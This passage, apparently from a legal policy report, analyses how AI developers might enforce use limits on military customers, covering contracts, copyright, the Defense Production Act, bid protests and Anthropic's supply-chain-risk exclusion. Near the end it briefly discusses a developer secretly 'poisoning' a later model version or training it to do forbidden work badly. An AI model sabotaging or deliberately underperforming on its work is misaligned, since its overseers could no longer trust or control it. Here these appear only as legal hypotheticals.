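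Under *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit looks at where the plaintiff's right comes from and what remedy it wants. Megapulse had developed navigation equipment under contracts with the Coast Guard and wanted to stop the agency from releasing its technical data. The suit could go ahead in the district court because the company relied on its property rights and a trade secrets statute rather than on the contracts. By the same reasoning, a developer would be much better placed if Congress had enacted the same ban as its contract. The developer could then rely on the statute for its right and use the contract to show a personal injury. The government would reply that this was really a contract claim, and the developer would still have to show that the statute protects interests like its own.

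### Bitmanagement and the Navy

A developer might try copyright instead. Software companies usually license their products, and a customer who copies a program in ways the licence does not allow can infringe the copyright. Against a private customer, the owner can often get an injunction. Against the government, 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b) makes a suit for damages in the Court of Federal Claims the "exclusive action". The same limit protects contractors that infringe on the government's behalf and with its consent, so suing an integrator would probably not avoid this limit. Congress had already adopted a similar rule for patents, partly so that owners could not hold up wartime production.

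The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) shows what enforcing a licence term can achieve in practice. Bitmanagement made a program for viewing three-dimensional graphics, which the Navy used for virtual tours of its bases. In 2008 the Navy obtained 100 licences through a reseller, each for one computer. In 2012 the two sides agreed on a floating licence that let the Navy install the program widely but allowed at most 20 people to use it at once. The Navy began mass installation in 2013, but Flexera, the tracking program meant to enforce the cap, did not work as intended.

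Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 and lost at trial in September 2019, when the Court of Federal Claims held that the Navy had an implied licence to make the copies. In February 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that the Navy had an implied licence but held that the licence was conditional on using Flexera. Since the Navy had not met that condition, its copying was infringement.

Bitmanagement counted 429,567 copies and asked for $200 each, or $85,913,400. It had won on infringement, but in November 2022 the Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400, less than 0.2 percent of its claim, plus compensation for delay. The court based the award on the licence the parties would have negotiated when the infringement began, and decided that the Navy would have paid mainly for use rather than for every installation. According to Mondaq, the court found that only 635 people had used the program. The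 Federal Circuit upheld the award on January 7, 2025, eight and a half years after the company filed suit.

The award was defensible, since hardly anyone had opened most of the copies. But the method would work badly for a use restriction. The Federal Circuit said the government takes "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license" and owes a fair price for it. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance at any price, so a judge would have to imagine a deal that the company had rejected. The government could also point to competitors that allow any lawful use under agreements with the same $200 million ceiling. On that evidence, the extra licence fee might be close to zero.

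The developer's copyright claim might fail before a court considers damages. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a software licence infringes copyright only if the forbidden act involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. The Navy's violation involved copying, but an analyst who types a forbidden request into a properly installed model may have broken a promise without making any unauthorised copy. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

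### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

All this assumes that the restriction is clear enough for a judge to decide whether the department broke it. OpenAI reached a deal for classified networks on February 27, within hours of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. The company published the deal's main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions.

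The clause on weapons is much narrower than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which is not the same as human control of each attack. A judge would first have to find a rule that requires human control, because without one the clause would forbid nothing.

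OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing weapons before deployment cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control has no date. Unless an unpublished provision settles the point, a judge would have to decide whether "Department policy" means the policy in force when the contract was signed or the policy in force at the time of use.

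The surveillance terms in OpenAI's Pentagon deal changed within days. The original terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that this phrase did not cover public information. After a backlash, OpenAI announced new wording on March 2: "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence states that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data.

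The government could argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman similarly reads the phrase as leaving interpretation to the department. The digital rights group EFF objects that officials have long read the applicable law loosely enough to permit mass surveillance and have fought to keep courts from examining it.

OpenAI could respond that the clause must forbid more than illegal surveillance, because judges avoid interpretations that leave a clause with no effect, and a ban on illegal surveillance alone would add nothing to the law. The sentence about commercial data supports this reading. Agencies can often buy such data legally, so the parties presumably meant to forbid something the law allows. The new text also covers domestic surveillance in general, not just "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's reading seems the better one,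 but a member of its own staff has weakened it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, as claiming that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". If that were right, the clause would merely repeat the law, as the government would argue.

The word "intentionally" causes more trouble. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign agent's contacts, and it returns detailed profiles of 300 Americans. The department would say it was targeting the foreigner and the profiles were incidental. The published parts of the agreement do not define domestic surveillance or specify what officials must do with such results. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". A judge could probably find a breach if officials set out to track particular Americans, but probably not in the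 foreign agent example, which is harder to decide and more likely to arise.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violates it. Termination would end future use but not undo what had already happened, and the military's dependence on a model may make it unrealistic. OpenAI relies more on its "safety stack" than on termination or the courts. The stack consists of filters and monitoring that OpenAI runs itself in a cloud-only deployment, with cleared staff involved. If these work as described, OpenAI can see and block forbidden requests, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But if the filters block something legal, the department could complain that OpenAI has broken its promise to allow "all lawful purposes". The published clauses do not settle whether that promise or the safety stack takes priority.

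It is also unclear exactly what the parties signed. On March 3, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had agreed on the new surveillance wording but had not formally signed it. OpenAI's spokesperson said in September that the red lines were in the signed agreement. That month, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages the outlet had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They include a February 27 amendment whose "System Oversight" section the government had blacked out completely.

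Another document contained a request for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that would seldom refuse military requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it rejected the language and that the final agreement does not contain it. If the government's own lawyer could not immediately tell which text was in force, an outsider is unlikely to be able to judge what a court could enforce.

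### What the other laboratories accepted

Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also agreed to "any lawful purpose" on classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). Google's terms, from April 2026, appear weaker than OpenAI's. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes them as giving the company no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Under that term, if a Google filter blocked a lawful request, the department, not Google, would have grounds for complaint.

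The Google and xAI papers released to The Intercept have no oversight section. This may mean little, because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

### An order to supply

The government can also try to override a restriction openly. Before excluding Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials and services. Agencies routinely use the priority power, but *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the broader powers as largely untested. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

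Much would depend on what the government demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude without the two contractual bans, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary, and Congress plainly meant to authorise some compulsion. Anthropic would answer that it offers no unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that the Act does not clearly require a company to supply something it doesn't sell. The implementing regulations let a company refuse an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer rejects its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government on this point.

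Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it refused less would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Supreme Court has been sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from vague statutes. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those attempts, but the FBI was relying on a much more general statute. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is expression, which the First Amendment protects from government compulsion. The courts have not settled whether it is.

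A developer could get such an order before a judge far more easily than a breach of contract. It would challenge the government's power under a statute and the Constitution, so the Tucker Act should not send the case to the Court of Federal Claims. Rozenshtein thinks the developer would probably obey under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a district judge can sometimes grant within days. The judge could decide whether the statute permits that kind of order, but would have less room to question whether national defence needed the product, because the statute leaves that largely to what the president "deems necessary or appropriate". In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review how a president had used discretion that Congress had granted.

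The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This requirement is another possible ground for a challenge, but the statute attaches it to controlling the general distribution of a material, so the government would argue that it does not apply to an order to one company for one service.

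The administration never carried out the threat, and no court has ruled on these arguments. Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that President Trump was still turning to it in late October to increase fuel production. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would give a developer a clearer legal test to use in court, though a president who wanted to compel a company could first declare an emergency.

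## Bid protests and what they can stop

The Court of Federal Claims can rarely make the government keep a contract, but it can stop the government from awarding or carrying out a new one. A protest to GAO is the fastest way in procurement law to do this. If a bidder files in time, the agency normally has to halt the purchase at once, before anyone has ruled on the complaint. A protest seldom helps a developer defend a use restriction, though, because Congress designed the procedure to protect fair competition for contracts.

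### Where to protest and by when

A bidder can complain to the agency itself, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims.

| Forum | Deadline for filing | Pause on the contract | Time to a decision | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Before bids are due, if the complaint is about the tender; otherwise 10 days after learning the grounds | Usually, if the protest is early enough | The agency aims for 35 days | Can change its own decision |
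| GAO | The same, with extra time after a required debriefing | Automatic, if GAO's notice reaches the agency in time | 100 days at most | Recommends |
| Court of Federal Claims | No fixed number of days, but obvious faults in a tender before bidding closes | None without an injunction or the government's agreement | No limit | Orders |

At GAO, the contracting agency has 30 days to answer the protest, and the protester then has 10 days to respond. GAO told Congress in November 2026 that it had decided every protest of the past fiscal year within its 100-day limit. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 had stopped its protest work for 43 days, with 249 cases open, and GAO extended the deadlines to match.

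The court has no such timetable. Its judges review the agency's own record of the purchase and ask whether the decision was unreasonable or illegal. Under *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007), a bidder who notices an obvious problem in a tender loses the right to object once bidding closes. The court can forbid an award or make the agency evaluate the bids again, but the only money it can give a protester is the cost of preparing the bid and proposal.

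Congress also told the judges, in 28 U.S.C. § 1491(b)(3), to give "due regard to the interests of national defense and national security" and to the need to resolve the case quickly. The provision does not exempt defence contracts from injunctions, and the court has halted some very large ones.

### The automatic pause and the override

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires the pause. If a company protests before the award, the agency may not award the contract once GAO has told it of the protest. After an award, the agency must order the winner to stop work if GAO's notice arrives within 10 days of the award or within five days of the date offered for a required debriefing, whichever is later. At a debriefing, the agency explains to a losing bidder why it lost. Bidders for defence contracts can ask follow-up questions afterwards, and the five days then run from when the department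 answers.

GAO has a day to notify the agency of a protest, so a careful lawyer files at least a day before the deadline for the pause. GAO can still decide a protest that comes too late to trigger the pause.

A small case of deployment lock-in developed within a few months when an Air Force contractor kept working throughout a bid protest. In the *ATP Gov* decision of December 2024, GAO found fault with the award because the company's product did not meet the tender's requirements, and it recommended that the Air Force reevaluate the proposals or reissue the tender. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* (2025) recounts that the Air Force refused, saying that changing course would bring unacceptable delays and costs it did not specify.

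The department can also override a pause. The head of the buying office must find in writing that "urgent and compelling circumstances" will not permit waiting for GAO. Once the contract has been awarded, a finding that performance is in the best interests of the United States is enough. No outside body has to approve the override in advance. The protester can ask the Court of Federal Claims to set it aside, a power the Federal Circuit confirmed in *RAMCOR Services Group v. United States* (1999).

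Some of the court's judges review overrides fairly strictly. In *Reilly's Wholesale Produce v. United States* (2006), the court asked whether waiting would have serious consequences, whether the agency had reasonable alternatives such as extending an old contract, and whether it had weighed the costs and the harm to competition. Other judges have objected that the statute does not list these factors.

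The department would have a strong argument for overriding a pause on a military AI contract if troops in combat needed a particular model and had no substitute. Its argument would be weaker if it relied only on Hegseth's general instruction to put new models into service within 30 days. If a wish for speed counted as an urgent and compelling circumstance, the department could override nearly every pause on an AI contract. A judge should recognize this, but the protester would first have to bring a second case, and the contract winner could keep working until the judge ruled.

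### How often protests succeed

Companies filed 1,688 cases with GAO in fiscal year 2025, 6 percent fewer than the year before. GAO decided 380 on the merits and upheld 53 of them, a sustain rate of 14 percent. The effectiveness rate, which also counts cases where the agency changed course voluntarily, was 52 percent. Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) shows that the effectiveness rate has stayed between 48 and 57 percent since 2021. The sustain rate has varied more, reaching 31 percent in 2023. *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025) attributes a jump in filings that year to one large procurement.

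An agency that takes corrective action may only rescore the bids or explain its decision better, and it can then choose the same company again. The 52 percent therefore does not mean that a developer has an even chance of winning a contract.

The Court of Federal Claims hears fewer protests, although the number more than doubled from 123 in fiscal year 2022 to 266 in 2024. According to SmallGovCon, the court's annual report does not give a success rate.

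The Air Force's refusal was the only case in fiscal year 2025 in which an agency did not follow GAO's recommendation, and GAO reported none in 2026.

Congress has recently made defence protests somewhat harder. Many purchases are task orders, which are placed under a larger contract the agency has already awarded. The defence act for 2025 raised the threshold for protesting a Defense Department task order from $25 million to $35 million, and only GAO can hear protests above that threshold. Below it, the protester has to show that the order exceeds the larger contract's scope, duration or maximum value. The department could therefore add an AI model to an existing contract through a $20 million order, and competitors usually could not protest.

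The 2026 act went further with a "loser pays" provision. Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), by three Covington & Burling lawyers, says it imposes financial penalties on unsuccessful protesters in certain circumstances. Supporters of the provision thought GAO was receiving too many frivolous protests. The lawyers reply that the figures show no such excess, and the fall in filings supports them. A developer planning to test a novel legal theory would still have to consider the penalty.

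### Attacking an "any lawful use" clause in a tender

If the department invites bids for an AI model and requires every bidder to accept any lawful use, a developer that bans mass surveillance cannot truthfully agree. It could protest before bids are due and argue that the clause unduly restricts competition. Procurement law allows restrictive terms only as far as the agency's needs require.

The developer would have some good evidence. The department used Claude on classified networks while both of Anthropic's bans were in force, and Hegseth praised the model's capabilities three days before excluding the company. Under the department's procurement rules, its buyers have long had to accept commercial software on the licence terms the seller customarily offers the public, unless those terms conflict with procurement law or fail to meet users' needs. A developer that imposes the same ban on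 all its customers could call it a customary term.

The department would probably defeat both arguments. They depend on what the department needs, which it initially decides for itself. It would argue that it needs to be free of a supplier's restrictions during an operation. GAO asks whether an agency's explanation is reasonable, and it gives more latitude where a requirement concerns national defence or human safety. An agency may also change its mind about what it needs, so the department's earlier acceptance of the bans would not be decisive.

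The developer would have a better chance if the purchase were narrow. If the department were buying a tool to summarise maintenance manuals, officials would struggle to explain why the supplier must also permit its use in autonomous weapons. They could answer that uniform terms are simpler to administer and that a model bought for one task is often used for others. GAO might accept this, but the department would at least have to defend the clause for that purchase.

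Winning the protest would not preserve the ban for long. GAO would recommend a new tender that let the developer compete, and the department could then give higher marks to bids without restrictions. The pause would apply only to the new contract. If a competitor's unrestricted model was already running under an older agreement, the military could keep using it, and the protest might prolong that arrangement.

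### Attacking an award to a less restricted rival

A developer might instead submit a bid with its restriction intact, lose to a company that accepts any lawful use, and protest the award. If the tender required bidders to accept any lawful use, the protest fails immediately, because a bid that rejects a mandatory term is ineligible. The developer should have challenged that term before bidding closed.

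If the tender did not mention usage terms, the developer could argue that the department marked it down on an unannounced criterion. Agencies have to evaluate bids on the criteria they publish, but they can consider matters reasonably connected to them, and a criterion like "operational flexibility" might be broad enough to cover a usage policy. The developer would also have to show a "substantial chance" that it would have won without the error, which is the usual test for standing after an award (Hertling, 2025, *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States*). Even if the protest succeeded, the department could rewrite the tender to say plainly that it prefers unrestricted models.

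Companies can equally use protests to challenge restrictions. The complaint in *ATP Gov* was that the winning product failed a material requirement. Suppose a tender required a model to be available for any lawful use, and the department chose a developer whose filters, like OpenAI's "safety stack", might block some lawful requests. A losing competitor with no filters could make the same complaint. If GAO agreed, the department would have to drop the requirement or choose a model without the filters.

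Bid protests could work well for enforcing one existing limit on military AI, the ban in section 1532 on DeepSeek and certain other foreign suppliers, because that ban covers what the department buys. A company that lost to a product built on DeepSeek's model could allege a breach of the section, and if it filed in time, the contract would be paused automatically while GAO considered the case. But a competitor must want the contract enough to pay for the protest.

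### Subcontractors and *Percipient.ai*

Only an "interested party" can protest. Under the statute that lets the Court of Federal Claims hear protests, that party can object to a tender, to an award or proposed award, or to an alleged breach of any law or regulation "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement" (Crouch, 2025, *Non-IP En Banc*). The last ground seems broad enough to help companies that never bid, and an AI company tested that reading.

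Percipient.ai sells an AI platform for analysing images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images for the military and intelligence agencies, awarded work in this area to CACI, a large contractor. Percipient had not bid or joined another bidder's team. According to Pillsbury's *No Bid, No Protest*, Percipient complained that the agency had not fairly considered its platform, although a statute requires defence agencies to prefer commercial products. Percipient wanted to supply part of the project, and the main contract was no longer open.

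In June 2024 three judges of the Federal Circuit let the case proceed. The full court reversed that result on August 28, 2025, by seven votes to four. The majority opinion, *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. US* (Hughes, 2025), held that "interested party" means the same thing in all three parts of the statute. The term covers an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest depends on who gets the contract. The Supreme Court declined on January 12, 2026, to hear the company's appeal (SCOTUSblog, *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*).

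The majority's rule has a practical justification. A large defence project can have hundreds of subcontractors, and many more companies would like to join. According to Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies “Interested Party” Status in Percipient.ai v. United States*, Judge Clevenger warned when the first panel ruled for Percipient that the decision could create thousands of new protesters and slow major programmes.

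The drawback is that some procurement laws become hard to enforce. The preference for commercial products is most valuable to specialised companies like Percipient, which often cannot bid for a whole project. If the main contractor ignores the preference after winning, the other bidders have little reason to protest and the specialist has no right to.

GAO applies a similar definition. A developer whose model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir, therefore cannot protest the main contract unless it could realistically have bid for it. Others with an interest in how the military uses AI, such as civil liberties groups and people under surveillance, cannot protest either, even when the purchase breaks a statute, because they are not bidders.

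### Prototype agreements

These rules apply to procurements, and other transaction agreements are not legally procurements. GAO will consider only whether an agency is wrongly using such an agreement in place of an ordinary contract, and only if the protester objects before the award. It will not review how the agency chose the winner. *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* (Solosky and McCarty, 2025) describes the case of MD Helicopters, which wanted to build a prototype Army reconnaissance aircraft. GAO turned the company away in 2019. A federal district court in Arizona then did the same, saying that such disputes belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

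The judges of that court disagree about how many of these cases they can hear. In *Hydraulics International v. United States* (2022), the Army wanted one prototype of a ground power unit for helicopters and could later buy 150 more without a new competition. The court agreed to hear the protest because losing the prototype shut the company out of the later purchase. Taft's *COFC Confirms Its Jurisdiction Over Protests of OTA Solicitations for Follow-On Production* reports that in 2024 the court also claimed jurisdiction over the production contracts that follow a prototype, even when the agency makes them as other transaction agreements.

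Judge Armando Bonilla went furthest in *Raytheon v. United States*, a February 2025 ruling on a missile defence award that Blank Rome's *Claims Court Breathes Life into Another Path to Protest OTAs* (2025) puts at $648.5 million. He called the Claims Court the "de facto forum" for these disputes. On his reading, the court can review an agreement intended to give the government a direct benefit in products or services, which would probably include an agreement to supply a working AI model.

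Four months later, Judge Hertling took a narrower view in *Telesto*. The Army was running a seven-step competition to replace five business systems, and Telesto alleged that its rival Accenture had faked part of a demonstration. Hertling ruled that the court could decide whether the Army met the legal conditions for using a prototype agreement, but had no power over how it ran the prototype phase. The project would become a "proposed procurement" only after successful prototyping, once the Army decided to award a follow-on contract. He called this interval "an effective jurisdictional blackout". He acknowledged that the Federal Circuit had not directly resolved the jurisdictional question, but said Telesto would have lost on the merits anyway.

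There is a reasonable case for exempting prototype agreements from bid protests. Congress created these agreements so that agencies could experiment with companies that avoid ordinary procurement, and months of litigation over each experiment would defeat that purpose. *Saving Other Transaction Agreements from Bid Protest Review* (2024) makes a similar argument and asks Congress to settle the matter by defining "procurement" in the statute. But an AI model can be in practical use while it is still officially a prototype, as Claude was on classified networks. The military can therefore come to depend on a model largely during a phase that no court will review.

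*Telesto* would be a serious obstacle to a developer whose terms the department changed halfway through a prototype. Bonilla's approach would help more, but the developer would still need a competition to protest. The department negotiated directly with Anthropic over an existing deal, and OpenAI's February 2026 terms came in an amendment. A competitor could argue that such an amendment was a new purchase that the department should have opened to bids. That argument sometimes succeeds with ordinary contracts when a change goes well beyond what the original competition covered, but applying it to a prototype agreement would be new.

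Section 3252 also limits bid protests by suppliers that the department has excluded as supply chain risks. If the department uses its power under that section to withhold its reasons for an exclusion, the exclusion cannot be reviewed in a bid protest, either at GAO or in court. The supplier has to challenge it through another kind of lawsuit.

### The JEDI cloud contract

The best-known protest over military computing took place between 2019 and 2021 and concerned the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI. JEDI was to be a single cloud system where the whole Defense Department could store data and run software, including AI. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years and would go to one company.

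The department chose Microsoft on October 25, 2019. Amazon, which many had expected to win, protested in the Court of Federal Claims on November 22. It said that officials had made errors in evaluating the bids and that President Trump, who had often attacked the company and its founder Jeff Bezos, had improperly pressed them to choose someone else. Because Amazon went to the court rather than GAO, its protest did not automatically pause the contract. Microsoft could do preparatory work while the department got ready to start the main work in February.

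On February 13, 2020, less than three months after Amazon filed, Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the work. She thought Amazon would probably succeed on a technical point, because Microsoft's price for one test scenario seemed to be based on a kind of data storage that did not meet the tender's requirements. The government had warned that delay would harm national security, but she decided that this did not outweigh the case for an injunction. Amazon had to put up $42 million to cover losses if the injunction turned out to be a mistake.

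The department then asked for time to correct the evaluation, and in April the judge sent the matter back to it. On September 4, 2020, the department announced that Microsoft had won again. Amazon revised its complaint, and the injunction stayed in place. In January 2021, the department told Congress that it might reconsider the whole project if the court let the allegations about Trump go forward, because that would mean much longer litigation. On April 28, the judge refused to dismiss the allegations. On July 6, 2021, the department cancelled the contract, saying that its needs had changed and JEDI no longer met them.

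The protest therefore stopped JEDI completely, although no court gave final judgment against it. After seventeen months under an injunction, the 2019 contract looked out of date, and the department gave up its plan to rely on one company. In December 2022 it awarded the replacement, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. This was a considerable success for Amazon, but the department had to wait more than three years after the first award for a comparable system, a delay that those who favor speed can fairly cite.

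The case ended before any ruling on whether Trump had interfered. During the delay, individual armed services kept buying commercial cloud computing under other contracts. The delay was as effective as it was because Microsoft had barely begun work. An injunction against a new AI contract would have less effect if the same model was already in use under an older one.

The litigation also did not concern what the military would run on the system. Google had raised that issue in October 2018, when it withdrew from the competition, saying in part that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It did not file a protest, and it is hard to see what grounds it would have had.

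## Challenging an order that excludes a developer

A bid protest is of little use to a developer that the department has excluded from all its purchases. The developer has to challenge the exclusion itself. The arguments it can make, and the court that can hear them, depend on which power the government used.

### Dropping a supplier and excluding one

The department doesn't need special powers to stop buying from a developer. It can let an agreement lapse, end it for convenience or pick a competitor, and a company that has only lost a customer will rarely win in court. Anthropic never disputed this. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, used the same point against the government, arguing that officials who wanted to "break up with a vendor" already had ordinary powers to do it.

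Agencies usually keep a company from winning future work by debarring it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency has to tell the company its reasons and give it 30 days to respond, and debarment normally lasts no longer than three years. The typical grounds are fraud, bribery and seriously bad performance, and openly declining a contract term would be hard to fit among them.

The department instead used two statutes that Congress wrote mainly to guard against spies and saboteurs. Section 3252 comes from the defence act for 2011, which Lawfare says came after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress passed FASCSA in December 2018, amid alarm about Russian antivirus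 software and Chinese telecommunications equipment. FASCSA gave every federal agency a similar power over its own purchases.

| Element | Section 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates the risk | Sabotaging a system, maliciously introducing unwanted function, or "otherwise" subverting it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously introducing unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise" manipulating it |
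| Feared result | Someone spies through the system, or denies, disrupts or degrades its function | Someone spies through the product, or denies, disrupts or manipulates its function |
| Reach | Technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
| Advice beforehand | Senior officials' recommendation, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Joint recommendation by the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
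| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus which purchases the exclusion covers |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice of the recommendation, then 30 days to reply |
| Urgent cases | No special rule | The agency may act first, but must then give notice and consider the reply as soon as practicable |
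| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

### Why Anthropic needed two cases

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not rule on the FASCSA designation, which only the D.C. Circuit can review. The D.C. Circuit could not hear a direct challenge to the section 3252 designation, the president's order to other agencies or Hegseth's post about contractors. Either designation alone was enough to keep Claude out of the department's national security systems, so Anthropic had to win both cases to get back in.

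Section 3252 bars bid protests when the department withholds its reasons, and the bar ends with the words "or in any Federal court". A government lawyer could argue that those words rule out every kind of lawsuit. Another Lawfare commentary suggests that the bar may cover only the decision to keep the reasons secret, not the finding of risk. The question did not decide the California case, where the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

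In Washington, the obstacle was instead jurisdiction. FASCSA lets a company petition over a "covered procurement action", such as an order telling a contractor to drop a subcontractor, but a general finding that a company is a risk might not qualify. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the D.C. Circuit judges asked in April whether the department had taken any such action and whether they had jurisdiction. They also called the issues "novel and difficult". Anthropic filed a second petition after Hegseth refused in June to reconsider the exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit joined the two cases. On September 25 it denied both petitions on the merits, which means it accepted that it could hear them.

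### What counts as a supply chain risk

The department's reasons came almost entirely from a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Michael wrote on March 2. He argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to "an operational veto" and that this alone met the definition in section 3252. He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he cited Anthropic's statements to the press. The operation that the executive had asked about was reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the episode.

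By the time Lin ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin held that the evidence did not meet section 3252's definition, which she read as covering covert acts rather than "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Arguing stubbornly over a contract does not make a supplier an adversary. She saw no basis for inferring that a company that had openly stated its limits for months would turn to sabotage. Any software supplier could in theory hide something in an update, and the department tested each new version of Claude before using it.

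The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied a broader definition. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts, they held that a person can "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function without any bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

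There is a good argument for this reading. Congress put the word "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and it replaced section 3252's "adversary" with "any person". The law's purpose also gives the reading some support, because soldiers relying on a system that refuses an order in combat are in the same danger whatever its developer intended. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can be an operational risk without any intent to sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

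Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Because the list includes sabotage and malicious functions, she thought the term required intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, so the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the 2021 attack on the Capitol, when it used the specific examples in a criminal statute to narrow a broad phrase beginning with "otherwise". FASCSA is a different kind of law, but *Fischer* helps Henderson's reading because FASCSA's phrase is "otherwise manipulate".

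The two courts' interpretations do not formally conflict. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because Congress defined the risk more narrowly in that section. But if the majority is right about FASCSA, a future secretary who wants to exclude a developer has little reason to use section 3252.

### An openly stated restriction under each reading

Suppose a developer tells the department from the start that it forbids using its model for mass surveillance of Americans. The table applies each judge's reasoning to four ways the developer might act on that ban. The courts ruled only on Anthropic's conduct, so the other answers are inferences.

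| What the developer does | D.C. Circuit majority, under FASCSA | Judge Henderson, under FASCSA | Judge Lin, under section 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the ban in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing it | Probably a risk, if the developer also trains future versions | Not a risk | Not a risk |
| Openly trains the model to refuse such requests | A risk | Not a risk | Probably not a risk |
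| Runs filters that block such requests, with the department's knowledge | Probably a risk | Probably not a risk | Probably not a risk |
| Secretly trains the model to do such work badly | A risk | A risk | A risk, if the developer counts as an adversary |

Lin treated Anthropic as the first of these developers, whereas the majority emphasised the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. If Lin's description is right, the majority's reasoning depends on a prediction that Anthropic would build its contractual limits into a later version of Claude. The statute covers a "risk", so the department did not have to wait for Anthropic to do this, but a prediction about future training supports an exclusion less strongly than evidence of something the company has already done.

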